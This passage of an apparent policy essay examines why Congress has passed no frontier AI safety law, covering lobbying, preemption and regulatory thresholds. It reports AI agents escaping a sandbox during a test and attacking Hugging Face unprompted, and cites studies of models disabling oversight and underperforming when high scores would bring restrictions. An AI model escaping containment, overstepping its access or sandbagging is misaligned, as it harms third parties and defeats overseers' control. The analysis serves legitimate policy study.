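Voluntary action can be faster than law. If the Accord's signatories keep to their timetable, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in January 2028. Companies can also change a safeguard as soon as it fails, without waiting for legislation. But legislation isn't always slow once politicians agree on it. For example, SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it.

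Companies have a poor record of keeping earlier promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and at least one other company have weakened or dropped a pledge to pause. *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026), a Security Boulevard commentary, also claims that companies have complied inconsistently with industry pledges, though a commentary is weaker evidence than a direct audit.

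Companies have mostly continued to publish frameworks and evaluate their models, which is a relatively small burden. They have backed away from promises to halt dangerous models, a step that could lose them their position in the market. The Accord's commitments are of the first kind, so its signatories may well keep them. A binding rule would add most by requiring companies to halt a dangerous model, because it would also apply to competitors and a company could not withdraw from it when a rival caught up.

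## Do voters, lobbying and party politics explain why so little has been enacted?

Politics explains much of why so few AI laws have been enacted, but voters' indifference and campaign money matter less than the number of people who can block a federal bill. California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws before AI became a major election issue. Congress has enacted none, although it answers to the same voters. A federal bill has to get through several committees, win 60 votes in the Senate and get past a president who opposes most AI regulation. Supporters of a federal bill also disagree about what should happen to state laws.

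### Low salience

If few people base their vote on an issue, politicians can safely ignore what the majority thinks about it. This explanation predicts that strong support for AI rules will produce little law until politicians fear losing votes, and that they will then move quickly.

The election of 3 November 2026 was the first good test. In the NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). AI came up in an estimated 40 per cent of congressional races (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centres, won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

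Most of these voters were probably not thinking about rogue agents. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked for reasons, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48 to 25 per cent, and a link remained after the researchers allowed for party and ideology. But The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to other causes of the election result, including the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of a president's party.

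Politicians' behaviour fits the theory better than the exit poll does. When voters objected to data centres near their homes, politicians responded within months. Texas governor Greg Abbott had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but as the backlash grew he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres, though he still lost the election.

Still, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York got frontier AI bills through their legislatures when few voters were following the subject. Public inattention doesn't stop a determined legislator, but it lets organised opponents weaken a bill with little risk of a backlash, as they did with the definition of an incident in SB 53.

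### Campaign money

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. An industry can use one to defeat a few critics and frighten the rest. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, accuses the largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, of trying to intimidate lawmakers this way. If the tactic works, we would expect candidates who favour regulation to lose or soften their views.

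Leading the Future wants a federal framework in place of state rules, as Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Its main opponent, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. The fundraising totals below come from election filings reported in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

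| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Major donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled at the time | 10 |

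Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent is a poor measure of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost. The two networks put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

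The industry's best-known victory was over Bores, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can hardly explain his defeat. The campaign also lost the industry a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected. Wiener won his seat in Congress with Public First's help.

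Leading the Future also could not count on the politicians it helped. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he then publicly supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

The money may have had more effect on bills than on elections. According to NDTV Profit, access to legislators is especially useful for blocking or diluting a bill, which is much easier than passing one. This influence is hard to measure, because a legislator who drops an amendment may leave no record of why. The money arrived too late to explain Congress's inaction before August 2025, when Leading the Future began.

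Critics suspect that donations have already shaped the Democrats' plans. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that members of the House Democratic commission on AI received unusually large support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. But one co-chair, Ted Lieu, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, which the industry had little reason to request. Leading the Future endorsed another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer, who proposed a bill that asks a federal agency to write standards. However, donors may have chosen Gottheimer because he already held moderate views.

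### Do companies ask for rules that suit them?

*OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets regulators or legislators to serve its interests. Sacks argued that the leading laboratories wanted complicated rules that only they could follow, so that start-ups could not compete.

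There is reason to be suspicious of AI companies' lobbying. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's stricter 2024 bill, and asked the state to strengthen SB 53 only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Bores mocked the company for claiming to have supported "all the bills they lobbied against". But the leading companies don't want the same rules. Anthropic funded one side and OpenAI's president the other in the same election campaigns. The state laws also exempt start-ups that don't train frontier models.

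If the industry had captured Congress, there would also be more legislation than there has been, because the biggest companies would already have the light national law they wanted, displacing state rules. Companies have been better at removing costly requirements than at getting the laws they want, and they sometimes fail to stop laws they oppose. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, opposed a broad Connecticut AI law at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

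### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

A governor or president can veto a bill that legislators have passed, or threaten a veto to get a weaker one. If executive opposition is the main obstacle, bills should become law where the executive is willing to sign them and fail or be weakened elsewhere.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million training a model with over 10^26 computing operations. They would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage in certain ways, be able to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing it and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

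Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and also takes no account of the setting. The main difference is that SB 53 has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. Newsom was probably more concerned about the burden on an important Californian industry than his stated reasons suggest.

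Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He was then running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but the bill's text supports him fairly well. Its reportable incidents included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of one of the bill's listed catastrophes. The state would not have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, as it could under SB 53.

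The deadline would have been 72 hours. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

It is harder to know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's staff were misreading alerts, or might have checked only that the company had a policy on alerts.

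Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said after the attack that they did not regret doing so. Khanna reasonably prefers federal regulation, but Congress has not enacted any.

### The White House and Utah

In 2026 the White House helped to stop a bill by a Republican, Doug Fiefia. HB 286 would have required large frontier developers in Utah to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate. On 12 February a White House office had written to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

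In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. Many things can decide a single primary, but the result suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, who says he withdrew HB 286, plans to reintroduce it next session.

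The White House had more influence over Utah's Republican legislators than over Democrats. Illinois's Democratic governor signed a frontier AI law despite the administration's opposition, and all three states with such laws had Democratic governors. The administration's opposition therefore fits well with which states enacted these laws.

### Trump and the veto

Congress has never sent President Trump a frontier safety bill to sign or veto, but his opposition affects what legislators think is worth attempting. When AI executives called for a slower pace in September, he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

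Trump accepts some government control of AI. Kahn and Forlini report that the administration asked OpenAI to hold back the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack. After talks about safeguards, OpenAI released it widely on 9 July, the day the attack began. But Trump's June order on AI testing expressly ruled out a compulsory licensing scheme. He seems to prefer informal pressure, which he can apply and withdraw as he likes, to rules that also bind his own officials.

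The election doesn't remove this obstacle. The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and all the Democrats voted together, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Democrats may not stay united on AI. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) describes a split between those who want to challenge technology billionaires and those who favour a friendlier approach to innovation.

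### Preemption

A federal law can set a ceiling or a floor for state rules. Suppose Congress required an audit every two years and Illinois required one every year. The Illinois requirement would be void if the federal law were a ceiling, but would remain in force if it were a floor, which overrides only weaker state rules.

Companies mostly want a federal law that bars stricter state rules, so that they can follow one set of rules. State legislators and safety groups will accept a federal law only if states can still set stricter rules. If each side would rather have no federal law than the other side's version, Congress will pass nothing, even if most members want some kind of safety rule.

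On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Prominent Republicans, including Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, had criticised the ban. It would have removed state rules without putting federal safety rules in their place, so the vote does not show that all 99 senators oppose federal preemption of state AI laws in general. Some might accept it as part of a strong federal law.

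Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some of the money in a federal broadband programme. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still has to persuade judges or Congress. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast.

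In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws that House members had drafted. Fiefia, one of the signatories, later argued that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The same dispute has divided the FRONTIER Act's two main authors, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan's rewrite in November turned the House bill's ceiling into a floor, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

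The industry's strongest argument is that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, though only 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

The argument is weak for frontier safety because the three state laws are already very similar. If a federal law were as strict as Illinois's, a floor would at first preserve few stricter state rules, so the dispute is mostly about what states may do later. Fiefia has suggested a compromise in which the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states would stay in charge of subjects such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

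### Rival committees

Congress divides responsibility for AI among committees that cover commerce, science, national security and many other subjects. Each chair can delay a bill and has a reason to protect the committee's jurisdiction. As one would expect, Congress has produced many narrow bills and few broad ones. Obernolte's AI package, for example, ended up as separate bills before different committees.

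In February 2025, Obernolte was trying to set up a House select committee on AI, a special panel drawn from across the chamber. He told Axios (2025) that existing committees were resisting because they felt "like we want to steal their jurisdiction away". Later that year, Speaker Johnson refused to reconvene the House's bipartisan task force on AI, and Democrats formed their own commission instead, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*.

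The attack on Hugging Face revived the idea of a Senate select committee on AI. Two Democratic senators, Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján, asked for one in September. Luján cited the July incidents and wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane", as Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

A third Democrat, John Hickenlooper, made the proposal part of the contest to lead the Senate's new majority. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders, who expect to chair committees, were noncommittal. Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said taking AI away from his committee "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). On 1 December Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen. Lau and colleagues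 report that Schumer had not said whether he supported the proposal. Some incoming House committee leaders were also lobbying against a select panel.

Rivalry between committees is a better explanation for why bills are delayed than for why they fail, because party leaders can combine committees' work when they want a law badly enough. A select committee may not speed up legislation much, since the one Luján proposes would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate, while the existing committees kept their powers. Schumer formed a bipartisan working group on AI in 2023, which produced a report, but Hickenlooper now says there is "a perception that we haven't done anything".

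### Focusing events

For years, some experts predicted that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", Kahn and Forlini's phrase, which refers to the American nuclear accident of 1979. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) when such an event matters. He argued that a major law becomes likely when three largely independent "streams" come together: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have prepared, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. He called this brief opportunity a policy window.

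Disasters mainly affect the first stream, and Kingdon thought they seldom put a subject high on the agenda unless they confirm an existing worry or follow similar events. The attack on Hugging Face did both. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, doubted that the attack alone would prompt regulation, but noted that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials only months earlier.

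The other two streams, policy and politics, were not ready. In early December, legislators had no clear consensus on the core of a bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and the president and congressional majorities had not changed since the attack. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts no federal law in 2026. But the theory is easy to fit to events afterwards, because it doesn't specify how complete a proposal must be, or how favourable the politics, for a law to pass.

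Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come. It must also be concentrated in one place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at nearly the same time. An event can therefore qualify without killing anyone. Its effect depends heavily on whether organised groups use it to demand change. Those who benefit from existing policy try to play it down.

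### How long did earlier laws take?

In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing it for toxicity. The solvent killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Officials could seize the product mainly because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", officials might have lacked the authority. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

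Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Few Americans took it, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it. The *Washington Post* reported her story in July 1962, and Congress tightened drug law within three months.

| Event | Harm in the United States | Proposals already under discussion | Federal law | Time taken |
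|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Drug bill, since 1933 | June 1938 | 8½ months |
| *Post* story on thalidomide, July 1962 | Few known cases | Senator Kefauver's drug bill, since 1961 | October 1962 | Under 3 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 1989 | Severe pollution; no deaths in the grounding | Oil spill bills, since the 1970s | August 1990 | 17 months |
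| Colonial Pipeline hack, May 2021 | Fuel shortages; no deaths | Cyber incident reporting, since at least 2020 | March 2022 | 10 months |
| Hugging Face attack, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026 | Copied data; no injuries | Several AI safety bills, since at least 2023 | None by early December | 4½ months so far |

The *Exxon Valdez* case resembles the AI debate most closely. Congress had argued for years over whether a federal law on oil spills should displace stricter state laws, and after the spill it passed a law that let states keep their stricter rules. The Colonial Pipeline hack shows that a cyberattack can lead to a federal duty to report incidents even if nobody dies. Millions of people could see the damage from both events on television or at a petrol station, whereas the agents at Hugging Face left no comparably visible damage.

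The table overstates how often disasters lead to laws, because every earlier event in it led to one. In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Congress gave consumers the right to freeze their credit files for free, but it passed no general data security law in the next five years.

We should therefore not expect an incident without deaths to produce a statute in four and a half months. Only the thalidomide law came faster, and Kefauver had spent over a year preparing it. Congress also had little working time in 2026. In mid-September the House had one week left before a break that lasted until after the election. Congress would act by the end of May 2027 at the pace of the Colonial Pipeline law, and by mid-December 2027 at the pace of the oil spill law. Keith reports that none of the three speakers at a 1 December panel, who included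 Fiefia and CCIA's president, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

A law that follows an incident may also fail to address its cause. Thalidomide was unsafe, but the most important change in the law that followed in 1962 was a requirement to prove that drugs work, which came from Kefauver's long inquiry into the drug industry. Congress is likely to turn to whichever AI bill is closest to completion, and several current bills would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's.

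## Is the problem too uncertain or too fast-moving to legislate for?

AI systems change quickly, and nobody knows how likely one is to escape its developer's control. This makes it harder to write a good law, but it can't explain why Congress has passed none, because California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea all legislated on the same technology with much the same evidence. Uncertainty better explains why the American states chose to require disclosure rather than directly limit what companies may build. More direct arguments for passing no new law are that rules would let China take the lead and that existing law is enough.

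### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable within months, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that a rule would have prevented.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his account of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". For example, a hospital can easily decline to buy a scheduling agent, but it would struggle to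 switch the agent off ten years later, when nobody on its staff remembers how to schedule operations by hand.

Collingridge still saw hope for control, and advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions they could correct later. AI has developed differently. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now underlie products in health care, finance and education.

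The best case for waiting uses an idea from finance. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares regulators to a company that holds a "real option", the right but not the obligation to invest later. A regulator that waits can act once it knows more.

Waiting for evidence before imposing a rule can cost less than imposing it now or never, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain kind of AI test is dangerous. If it is, it has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a $30 billion disaster. A strict rule would prevent the disaster but cost companies $1 billion a year. Over two years, the rule would cost $2 billion, while having no rule would cost an expected $1.2 billion. Waiting a year to find out whether the tests are dangerous, and imposing the rule only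 if they are, would cost an expected $800 million: $600 million for the risk in the first year, plus a 20 per cent chance of paying $1 billion in the second.

Waiting saves money only if the legislature uses the time to find out whether the tests are dangerous. Even if they are, the first year will probably pass without a disaster, so a legislature that has learned nothing else will face almost the same choice as before. In this example, reliable information is worth more than $300 million, far more than it costs to fill in incident reports. Waiting is also a poor choice if the disaster might be irreversible, because no later rule could undo it.

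A legislature can therefore respond to the dilemma by requiring companies to produce the missing evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. It also warns against demanding too much proof before acting, and notes that calls for "evidence-based" policy helped to delay regulation and protect the industries in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

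The transparency laws rest on the same reasoning. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. Arnold and Llerena add that observing real incidents can help settle political disagreements as well as factual ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, also asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence.

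Rinehart himself writes that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. That is a good argument for incident reports, even if he didn't intend it as one. The evidence dilemma is a stronger objection to laws that prescribe particular safeguards than to incident reporting, because those safeguards may turn out to be useless.

### The pacing problem

Technology often changes faster than governments can regulate it. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) traces this "pacing problem" to a 2011 argument by the legal scholar Gary Marchant. The EU ran into it with the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators then had to scramble to cover generative models, according to CSIS.

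AI capabilities can advance a great deal while a bill is being written and passed. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow about 35-fold while a legislature spent three years on a bill.

A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concludes that doing nothing may be the best option, and that any rules should be temporary. Marchant prefers "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that nobody can enforce directly. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), he recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no statute on it. Soft law can work well when ignoring it carries an indirect penalty. For example,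 leading journals won't publish stem cell research that breaks agreed standards. But Marchant and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their commitments were met.

Some binding rules also stay useful longer than others. A statute that lists the safety tests a developer must run may be out of date within a year, but a duty to tell the authorities when an agent escapes its sandbox will make as much sense in 2030 as in 2026. Legislators can leave technical details to an agency, or set an expiry date so that they have to review the law. The speed of AI development is a reason to write laws this way, and it also makes waiting riskier, since the danger may grow in the meantime.

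### What should trigger a rule?

Legislators also have to decide which companies, models or events a rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which officials compare a quantity, such as training compute, with a fixed value and apply more scrutiny to anyone above it. A useful threshold is a compromise between what matters and what officials can measure.

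| Trigger | Attraction | Example of a mistake | An unreleased model in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy to define; spares small developers | Misses a smaller model that matches a larger one by working longer on each answer | Covered, unless the law also requires release |
| Developer's revenue | Officials can check it against company accounts | Misses a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model before it has customers | Covered if the developer is large enough |
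| Capability | Close to the danger itself | If based on general tests, misses a biology model that scores poorly on them but could help design a pathogen | Covered only after somebody has measured what it can do |
| An agent's permissions | Easier to observe than intelligence | Includes an office agent that can spend money but only reorders printer paper | May count as low-risk, because the sandbox is supposed to keep it off the internet |
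| Outcome | No need to predict risk | Misses an agent that takes over a power station's controls but is stopped before it cuts the supply | Covered only if it causes enough harm |

Most existing rules use training compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model is. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that compute is relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify, but doubts that it can be a complete long-term solution. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best tool for keeping the burden of regulation low.

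Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's capability, because developers can also improve results by letting the model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24 with these methods. None of the regimes the paper compares imposes duties based on the computing power a model uses after training.

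Fixed thresholds also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months. At that pace, the frontier moves from Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations to California's 10^26 in about 20 months, and cheaper models later cross the same thresholds. The same paper finds that regulators depend on developers' self-reported figures. Brookings reports that some observers also worry companies will stay just below a threshold to avoid the duties above it.

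*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. This suits an event like the Hugging Face attack, because a duty on the company can cover everything it does, including experiments with models it never releases.

A rule based on capability would depend on good tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a model can be dangerous in one field despite poor general scores. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A rule that applied only once a test had shown a model to be dangerous might also have come too late at OpenAI, whose agents broke out during a test of hacking ability.

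After the attack, Gleb Tsipursky proposed in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that Congress regulate what agents are allowed to do. An agent that summarises memos would face few rules, while one that can log in to live systems, run code or spend money would need limited credentials, human approval for major actions and a reliable way to shut it down. But a rule based on formal permissions might have required little of OpenAI, because it had never given its agents permission to use the internet.

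Stix and colleagues distinguish permissions from "affordances", the resources and opportunities that an agent's surroundings give it. A rule based on affordances would require a developer to consider what an agent could reach if its sandbox failed. That would have been a more useful question to ask about the July test.

Still, SB 53 applied to OpenAI even though frontier AI is hard to define. It was unclear whether the attack was reportable because most of the events listed in the act require serious harm. Legislators can set separate criteria for which companies a law covers and which events those companies must report. For example, they could use compute and revenue to identify large developers, then require them to report any escape from a sandbox.

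### Would rules hand the lead to China?

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an October 2025 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued against two bills, one on liability and one on compulsory testing. It predicted that developers would spend time and money on "bubble-wrapping" their products that they could otherwise use to maintain America's dominance, and that the country would fall behind in the global AI race. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has made winning that race, particularly against China, the main aim of its AI policy. Other governments face the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures if they think others won't.

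The argument is stronger the more a rule slows developers down. A compulsory pause could delay American companies by months, and a slow licensing process might do the same, but filling in California's short incident form could hardly change who leads.

Critics also doubt that one country can enforce its rules on developers elsewhere. It can if those developers want to sell in its market, which is how the EU and South Korea regulate American companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests also making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. That would work only as long as the participating countries controlled the supply of those chips. Neither method would reach a Chinese developer that used Chinese chips and sold only at home. But an American law would still apply to much of the industry. Bengio and colleagues cite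 a count in which 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2 per cent from China.

China also has its own interest in keeping AI under control. Brookings describes Chinese regulation as more prescriptive and centralised than California's, with compulsory registration of algorithms. This weakens the claim that Chinese developers face no rules, but it doesn't show that they bear the same safety costs, because China's main rules exempt AI that isn't offered to the public. An agreement between the two governments would answer the objection better than anything either could do alone, but so far they have announced little more than plans to talk.

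Some safety rules are worth having whatever China does. Better containment, for example, would have spared OpenAI the work of rebuilding its research cluster. Safety also matters to customers, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes safety and risk as a leading bottleneck to AI adoption, especially now that companies are introducing agents.

Even the Trump administration doesn't always put speed first. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme.

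### Does existing law already cover the harm?

Rinehart counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the federal level, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and court cases. He argues that a dedicated statute is often the least efficient way to govern a fast-changing industry. Judge Frank Easterbrook similarly argued in 1996 that the internet needed no special body of law, just as lawyers don't need a separate "law of the horse" to deal with people who sell horses or get kicked by them. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, reply that AI does need specific rules because it is opaque, acts autonomously and creates systemic risks.

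Easterbrook's view is partly right about AI. Negligence and consumer protection law apply to AI companies, and California is suing OpenAI under laws that don't mention AI. But these laws mostly work after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed.

They can also force a company to disclose information, but only once officials have a reason to ask. California's attorney general began his formal inquiry into OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face became public. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, the state might never have asked. No federal law requires a developer to report an escaped agent, and none of the documents Rinehart counts can make up for that.

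### Is loss of control too speculative to regulate?

Before July 2026, critics could find some support for this view in the scientific literature. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control in the strict sense, where people have no clear path to regaining it. Agents lost track of long tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Researchers had seen models deceive people and disable oversight, but mainly in experiments, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. In one experiment, which a sceptic could fairly call contrived, a model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers had told it to reach its goal "at all costs".

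A year earlier, Rinehart thought hurried state laws were a bad way to deal with speculative risks. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that people had dismissed earlier examples of AI models cheating as artificial, but find it hard to believe that OpenAI expected what happened in July.

According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity in order to escape human control. All three were present to a limited degree in July. The agents were able to break out, they attacked a company without being told to, and OpenAI's sandbox and monitoring failed to stop them. This is strong evidence that such behaviour also occurs outside artificial experiments.

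The attack is much weaker evidence about permanent loss of control. OpenAI could still shut its agents down, and the agents were trying to pass a test rather than gain power. Many of the test's exercises may also have had no solution, so an agent doing ordinary office work might have less reason to cheat. Forecasts of human extinction are about as uncertain as they were before the attack.

Critics can reasonably call the worst outcomes speculative, but break-ins have already happened. A law requiring companies to report and contain them doesn't depend on any view about extinction. Supporters of regulation can weaken their own case by overstating lesser failures. Stix and colleagues warn that without a clear definition of loss of control, people may raise false alarms that make the real danger seem remote.

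### Why some governments have no rules and others have weak ones

Congress and the California legislature had the same evidence and faced the same fast-moving technology, but only California passed a law. Scientific uncertainty can't explain the difference, and neither can the difficulty of defining a frontier model, since California found a definition good enough to start with. The China argument explains it better, because it matters more to a national government, which is responsible for foreign policy, than to a state. The White House has also used it against state laws. In Britain, ministers relied for years on the claim that existing law was enough, which helps explain why Britain has no law on frontier models.

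Uncertainty has more to do with which rules legislators chose than with whether they acted. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. We would expect this pattern if legislators weren't sure which safeguards worked, but also if companies had lobbied successfully against costly rules.

The history of SB 53 helps separate these two explanations. Legislators who lacked evidence had good reason to avoid strict controls but keep every provision that would produce evidence. California avoided strict controls, but the bill's backers also gave up audits and narrowed incident reporting to satisfy opponents. New York dropped compulsory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

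Uncertainty can explain why these states began with disclosure, but not why they required so little of it. Industry pressure explains that better. The belief that loss of control was speculative probably made the concessions easier, since few people in 2025 expected an AI agent to break into another company without injuring anyone.
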